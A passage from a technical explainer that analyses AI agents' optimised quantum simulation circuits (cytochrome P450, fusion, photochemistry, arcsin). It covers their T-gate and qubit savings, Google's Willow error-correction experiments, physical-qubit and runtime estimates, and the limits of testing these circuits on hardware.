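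The disadvantage of a one-hot register is that it needs more qubits. It takes 1,000 qubits to represent 1,000 choices, while a binary number takes 10. Caesura and colleagues had already tried one-hot registers for this kind of circuit and found them narrowly worse than lookups because of the extra qubits. They suggested mixing the two encodings, as the agents' circuit does.

The circuit has to cover 290 combinations of orbitals at a time. It assigns two of them to each one-hot qubit, which takes 145 qubits, and uses one more qubit, s, to record which of the two is selected. Picking the right angle bit from such a pair would normally take another AND. The agents avoided this by using an AND that the baseline already needed for every angle bit, to switch the rotation on or off. Let q be 1 if the rotation is on, and let M₀ and M₁ be the angle bits of the pair's two combinations. The circuit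 calculates β = qs once per rotation, sets α = q ⊕ β, and then calculates

(α ⊕ M₁)(β ⊕ M₀) ⊕ M₀M₁

The product M₀M₁ needs no AND here. It is 1 only if both combinations of the selected pair have the bit set, so the circuit can compute it from the one-hot qubits with CNOTs. Multiplying out the brackets leaves αM₀ ⊕ βM₁, because αβ is always 0 and the two M₀M₁ terms cancel. One AND per angle bit is therefore enough to give M₀ or M₁, depending on s, when the rotation is on, and 0 when it is off. Each rotation needs one more AND to compute β.

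Shirobokov and colleagues list the T gates in each part of the walk step:

| Part of the walk step | Baseline | Agents' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Decoding the selected term | 264 | 440 |
| Swapping spins | 928 | 464 |
| Preparing the weights, outer stage | 1,032 | 598 |
| Preparing the weights, inner stage | 5,888 | 2,264 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

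The inner stage of the weight preparation also uses a 126-qubit one-hot register, together with a five-bit binary number. This lowers the number of T gates per lookup from 1,968 to 390. The one-hot registers in these two places account for 96% of the T gates saved.

A small saving comes from the spin swaps. The baseline applies its rotations to the qubits for spin-up electrons, and reaches the spin-down electrons by swapping 58 pairs of qubits. Swapping two qubits leaves most of their possible states unchanged and only reverses the sign of one of them, (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2. The circuit can therefore swap all 58 pairs by checking whether an odd number of them are in that state and, if so, reversing the overall sign. The check takes as many T gates as one round of swaps, but the circuit can use the result for two rounds.

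Although one-hot registers are long, the circuit has fewer qubits than the baseline because it doesn't need the 247-qubit angle register. It also uses idle phase estimation qubits as extra workspace. Phase estimation prepares its 16-qubit register in stages, so 11 of those qubits are free for 45,440 of the 47,487 steps. The last 127 steps run without these 11 qubits and take 37,642 T gates each.

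Most of the 3% saving in steps comes from a tighter upper limit on the molecule's lowest energy, not from the circuit's design. The number of steps depends on this limit, which the agents lowered by 0.31 Ha using an approximate state that Lean could check. The older circuit could use the same limit, and the reduction would then be about 2.4-fold.

One-hot registers may help less with larger models of the enzyme, which would probably have more combinations of orbitals. At two combinations per qubit, 1,000 combinations would need 500 qubits. A designer could save qubits by encoding more of the selection in binary, but this would take more T gates.

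### What the specifications allowed

The three specifications gave the agents different amounts of freedom, and this explains part of the difference between the reductions:

| Simulation | States for which the circuit must work | How the energy operator is split into terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion stopping power | Only those that obey the exchange rule | Free |
| Photochemistry | Every state the qubits can hold | Free |
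| Cytochrome P450 | States of definite energy with 63 electrons | Fixed in advance |

The fusion result depends on the first row. If the circuit had to work for three or more electrons on one grid point, the cosine trick would fail. The move to positions brings no net gain by itself, so most of the 11.8-fold reduction would probably disappear. The older circuit also works for impossible states, so it does slightly more than the new one.

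This makes no difference to the science, because real electrons always obey the exchange rule and a simulation that starts in a permitted state stays in permitted states. The starting states that Rubin and colleagues describe are permitted. The team could have used the same rule to lower λ, so the agents deserve credit for the idea, even though it would not have met a stricter specification.

The idea could not be used in photochemistry, because the specification required covering every state. Forces that involve electrons make up about 78% of the older circuit's λ after the correction for the box width, compared with more than 90% in the fusion baseline. A specification limited to physically possible states might therefore allow another large reduction in steps. The saving is hard to predict, because the nuclei move and have larger charges than the protons in the fusion problem.

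The P450 specification fixed the list of terms and their weights, including the 261 orbital combinations that describe the repulsion between electrons. The agents therefore could not lower λ as they did in the fusion problem, and the number of steps hardly changed. A better set of terms could still reduce the resources the agents' circuit needs. But the circuit's one-hot registers suit this list, and a new list with many more combinations could offset some of the qubit savings.

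## How far the circuits are from Google's hardware at the end of 2026

The agents' smallest circuit needs 100 logical qubits, and the three simulations need between 333 and 6,033. Google's largest surface-code experiment stored one logical qubit. As of its latest published work on magic states, Google had yet to apply T gates to logical qubits during a computation.

### One logical qubit on Willow

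Willow, the superconducting processor behind these experiments, has 105 physical qubits on a square grid. Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, used it to store a logical qubit in surface codes of increasing size. The logical qubit's error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time they raised the code distance by two. Willow therefore operates "below threshold", meaning its physical qubits are good enough that adding more removes more errors than it introduces.

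The largest code had distance 7 and used 101 physical qubits. Its logical qubit had a 0.143% chance of error in each 1.1-microsecond round of checks, so an error is more likely than not within about 485 rounds, or half a millisecond. It kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit. The experiment tested only memory, so the logical qubit did no computation.

Google has tried some logical gates in another code, the colour code. In *Scaling and logic in the colour code on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lacroix, Bourassa and colleagues (2025) applied Clifford gates to a single logical qubit. They also used lattice surgery, which merges and splits patches, to move a logical state from one distance-3 patch to another. The transferred state matched the intended one to between 86.5% and 90.7%.

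T gates also need magic states. Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025), in *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, made them on Willow by cultivation, which tests a single state repeatedly and discards it if a check fails. Cultivation lowered the error about 40-fold, from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to roughly 10⁻⁴, and 8% of the attempts passed every check. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026), in *Bringing the magic*, announced on 15 October 2026 that the work had appeared in *Science*. The 40-fold reduction applies only to the magic states, although the headline of Rojas (2026), *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*, could suggest that it applies to the whole processor.

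The improvement was also lost in the next step. A distance-3 code is too small to protect a good state for long, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used 54 physical qubits to transfer the state to a distance-5 code that could later become a surface code. So many errors occurred while the state was stored in the larger code that states made with and without cultivation ended up about equally good. To keep the benefit of cultivation, Google will need larger codes with lower error rates.

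Even an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per T gate is far too high for the simulations. One run of the P450 circuit would contain about 131,000 faulty T gates, and one run of the fusion circuit would contain more than ten million. A run of the arcsin circuit would contain 0.37 on average, so about 69% of runs would have none. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the error rate to fall with the cube of the noise in the processor, so halving the noise would reduce the error rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

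In November 2026 Google researchers used up to 105 qubits to reach a 98.30% success rate on a task with a classical limit of 88.89%, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). A chip with 105 physical qubits has no room for a second distance-7 logical qubit, so this result does not bring the agents' circuits noticeably closer to running on Google's hardware.

Experiments on other machines have gone further with logical gates:

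- *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes logical CNOT, H and S gates on a 107-qubit chip. Together they generate all the Clifford gates. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously shown such a set with repeated error correction and without discarding failed runs.
- Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*, used lattice surgery on a 120-qubit IBM chip to entangle two logical qubits with a fidelity above 93%. Operations on three logical qubits reached between 78% and 93%.
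- The companies Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 trapped ions, Quantum.world reports. The researchers did not establish fault tolerance for the full computation.
- Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits.

Seventy logical qubits is not far from the 100 that the arcsin circuit needs, but the count is of little use without the qubits' error rates. A small code can correct only a few errors, and the simulations need logical qubits that almost never fail.

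### Three sizes of future machine

Shirobokov and colleagues compare their circuits with estimates of what future machines could handle. The figure for early machines comes from John Preskill's *Beyond NISQ: The Megaquop Machine* (2025), where "megaquop" means a million quantum operations. The ranges in brackets show how much the estimates vary.

| Machine | Logical qubits | T gates | Qubits × T gates |
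|---|---|---|---|
| Early fault-tolerant | – | – | about 10⁶ operations |
| Medium-term | 1,000 (500 to 2,000) | 10⁹ (3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹) | 10¹² |
| Application-scale | 10,000 (5,000 to 20,000) | 10¹¹ (3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹) | 10¹⁵ |

The P450 circuit, with 333 qubits and 1.31 × 10⁹ T gates, falls in the medium-term category. It needs fewer qubits than the central estimate allows, but 31% more T gates. The published circuit and DeepMind's updated baseline are also in the upper part of the medium-term range, so the agents moved the problem closer to the middle of the range without changing its category.

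The reductions make a clearer difference for the other two simulations. The older fusion circuit takes 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates, more than three times the highest estimate for an application-scale machine. The agents' circuit has 4,338 qubits and 1.06 × 10¹¹ T gates, almost exactly the central estimate for T gates. The photochemistry circuit's T-gate count fell similarly, from 8.04 × 10¹¹ to 1.00 × 10¹¹. Correcting the baseline's probable unit error would lower the older photochemistry count to about 3.8 × 10¹¹, still slightly above the highest estimate.

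None of the simulations comes close to fitting on an early machine. If one operation means one logical qubit for one step, the P450 circuit needs about 437,000 times the million operations available. Closing that gap would take more than 14 further 2.49-fold reductions. A single fusion run needs about 459 million times the limit.

The arcsin circuit fits within a million operations. It needs 369,800, while its baseline needs more than 100 million. This may be the most practical consequence of the 290-fold reduction, but arcsin is only one component of a program, and three calls to it would exceed a million operations before counting the rest.

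### From logical to physical qubits

A surface-code patch of distance d has d² physical qubits that hold the data and d² − 1 that check for errors. The total, 2d² − 1, is 17 for distance 3, 49 for distance 5 and 97 for distance 7. Google's distance-7 experiment used four more qubits to remove errors in which a physical qubit leaves the states 0 and 1 altogether.

A patch of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so a distance-7 patch can correct three. If the distance goes up by two, one more error has to occur at the wrong place and time before the logical qubit fails, which is much less likely when physical errors are rare. The logical error rate falls exponentially with distance, while the number of physical qubits grows only with its square.

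The required distance, d, depends on the length of the computation. Suppose a run of the P450 circuit may fail with a probability of 10%. Each logical qubit can then have an error of at most 0.1 / (4.37 × 10¹¹), or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³, per step. A step consists of d rounds of checks, and with physical errors of 0.001, the formula by Huggins and colleagues gives an error per round of 0.03 × 10^(−(d+1)/2). The error per step is 23 × 0.03 × 10⁻¹², or 6.9 × 10⁻¹³, at distance 23, which is too high, but it falls to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ at distance 25, which is within the limit.

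The table applies the same calculation to each circuit. The last column uses Litinski's fastest layout, which leaves space between patches so the machine can merge them.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits without free space | Physical qubits with free space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | 100 | 13 | 337 | 34,000 | 77,000 |
| Cytochrome P450 | 333 | 25 | 1,249 | 420,000 | 900,000 |
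| Fusion stopping power | 4,338 | 31 | 1,921 | 8.3 million | 17 million |
| Photochemistry | 6,033 | 31 | 1,921 | 11.6 million | 24 million |

These figures are rough because they leave out magic-state factories, which would raise them, and the denser surface-code layouts that Low and colleagues proposed in May 2026, which would lower them. By the same method, the older fusion circuit needs distance 33 and about 25 million physical qubits, and the updated P450 baseline needs about 1.3 million. The agents' circuits therefore need roughly a third fewer physical qubits in both cases, though most of their benefit is shorter running time.

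Better physical qubits would save much more. The table is based on an error rate that falls tenfold each time the distance rises by two, but on Willow it fell by a factor of only 2.14. If the error rate kept falling by that factor from the value measured at distance 7, the P450 circuit would need distance 79. Each logical qubit would then take 12,481 physical qubits, ten times as many as in the table, and the 333 logical qubits would take about 4.2 million, not counting free space.

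### How long a run would take

A simple estimate of running time assumes that the machine performs one T gate every 25 microseconds. This is the length of a step at distance 25 if each round of checks takes one microsecond, close to Willow's 1.1. The estimate also assumes that the T gates run one after another, magic states are always ready in time, and Clifford gates add no time.

| Computation | Older circuit | Agents' circuit |
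|---|---|---|
| Arcsin, one call | 11 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Cytochrome P450, one run | 16 hours | 9 hours |
| Photochemistry, one femtosecond | 233 days | 29 days |
| Fusion, one average run | 278 days | 31 days |
| Fusion, all 500 runs | 380 years | 42 years |

The P450 time would be practical for a research machine, but the fusion time would be too long, at least on a single machine performing one T gate at a time. The 500 fusion runs are independent, so ten machines could finish them in about four years and 500 machines in a month. Running T gates in parallel could shorten each run by an unknown amount. Simulating 100 femtoseconds of photochemistry would also take too long, at about eight years.

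Twenty-five microseconds per step may be too optimistic for the largest circuits. At distance 31 a step takes 31 microseconds, which lengthens the fusion run to 38 days. Before the machine can correct a T gate, a program called a decoder, which runs on an ordinary computer, also has to process the error checks. In the experiment by Acharya and colleagues, the real-time decoder took 63 microseconds on average for a distance-5 code. If every T gate had to wait that long, the P450 run would take 23 hours and the fusion run 77 days. Faster decoders would shorten the wait, but they would have far more data to process at distance 25 or 31.

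### Why a hardware run would not have tested the claims

Most of what DeepMind reported can be checked without a quantum computer. Anyone with a circuit's description can count its T gates and logical qubits, and running the circuit on a large enough machine would not make the counts more accurate.

A test on hardware can't show that the circuit does its job as fully as a proof can. Each run starts from one state and returns one reading, but the fusion theorem covers infinitely many cases, so no number of runs could test them all.

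Even one case would be hard to test. The fusion circuit's permitted error of 0.01 can change the probability of a measurement result by up to one percentage point. Estimating a probability near 50% to that precision takes about 2,500 runs, because the typical sampling error is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of runs. At 31 days each, the runs would take about 210 years on one machine. The experimenters would also need the exact probability for comparison, and if an ordinary computer could calculate it, the simulation wouldn't require a quantum computer.

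Google faced a small version of this difficulty in its cultivation experiment. Measuring an error of 10⁻⁴ in a single logical qubit by the standard method would have taken about 10⁸ measurements. Rosenfeld and colleagues developed a method that used cultivation itself to measure the error and needed only about 10⁴. This worked because they knew exactly which state they were trying to make.

If a hardware test gives a wrong output, the cause could be a mistake in the circuit or noise in the machine. An ordinary computer can check a small piece of a circuit by simulating it. The smallest interference block in the arcsin circuit, for example, uses six T gates and about five qubits, so it can be simulated completely. Running it on Willow would therefore only test the hardware.

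P450 is a partial exception among the simulations, because classical calculations now give the energies of the 58-orbital model. If a future machine runs the circuit, researchers could compare its output with those energies. Agreement would be good evidence that the machine works and that the specification describes the intended molecule, but it would add little to the proof that the circuit meets the specification.

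A run might not reveal a mistake in the physical model either. If a specification gave the simulated box the wrong width, the machine would simulate the wrong box, and its output would still agree with the theorem. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the output with laboratory measurements or read the specification carefully.

### What only a machine can show

The proofs assume perfect gates. Shirobokov and colleagues want to extend the specifications to cover error-correcting codes, chip layout and the routing of operations between distant qubits. Agents could then search for circuits that suit a particular machine. Such proofs would still depend on assumptions about how the hardware fails, which only experiments can test.

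Rare bursts of correlated errors are one reason to treat the estimates of code distance with caution. The estimates assume that physical errors are mostly independent, so that many seldom occur together. Acharya and colleagues also tested simpler codes, which correct only one type of error, up to distance 29, and found such bursts about once an hour. At that rate, there would be about nine bursts during a P450 run and more than 700 during a fusion run. A machine with millions of qubits could have them more often. Increasing the code distance may not help if one burst affects a large part of a patch, so engineers would have to prevent the bursts or limit their spread.

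The hardware's performance also changes over time. In the cultivation experiment, the logical error varied by about 10⁻⁴ over roughly an hour, which is as large as the error itself. Before taking the main data, Rosenfeld and colleagues spent about four hours tuning the chip with reinforcement learning, an AI technique that learns by trial and error. The tuning improved both the error and the share of attempts kept by about a factor of ten. A machine running for a month would need to adjust its settings without stopping the computation.

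Magic state factories are another source of uncertainty. Because cultivation discards most attempts, a factory produces states at irregular intervals, and the machine has to store spares or wait. It then has to move the states to the qubits that use them without blocking other operations. A simulation can estimate these delays, but the actual overhead will depend on the chip's failure rates and on how well its control software handles failures. The product of qubits and T gates doesn't include this overhead, which could affect the old and new circuits differently.

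### Angles that nobody has calculated

The photochemistry circuit could not run even if a suitable machine existed, because nobody has calculated the 3.3 million rotation angles between its walk steps. The older circuit needs more angles, and nobody has calculated those either.

The Lean proof shows that suitable angles and gate sequences exist, but it does not list them. Such proofs are common in mathematics. For example, someone can prove that an equation has a solution between 0 and 1 without finding it.

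Calculating the angles would take around 10¹³ basic operations if the work grew with the square of their number. An ordinary computer could do that without much difficulty, although rounding errors might require high-precision arithmetic, which would be slower. Shirobokov and colleagues cite a method for calculating the angles but mention none for finding the gate sequences that the proof shows exist.

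This probably matters little for the cost. If an explicit construction needed five times as many T gates for the rotations, the total would rise by about 1%.
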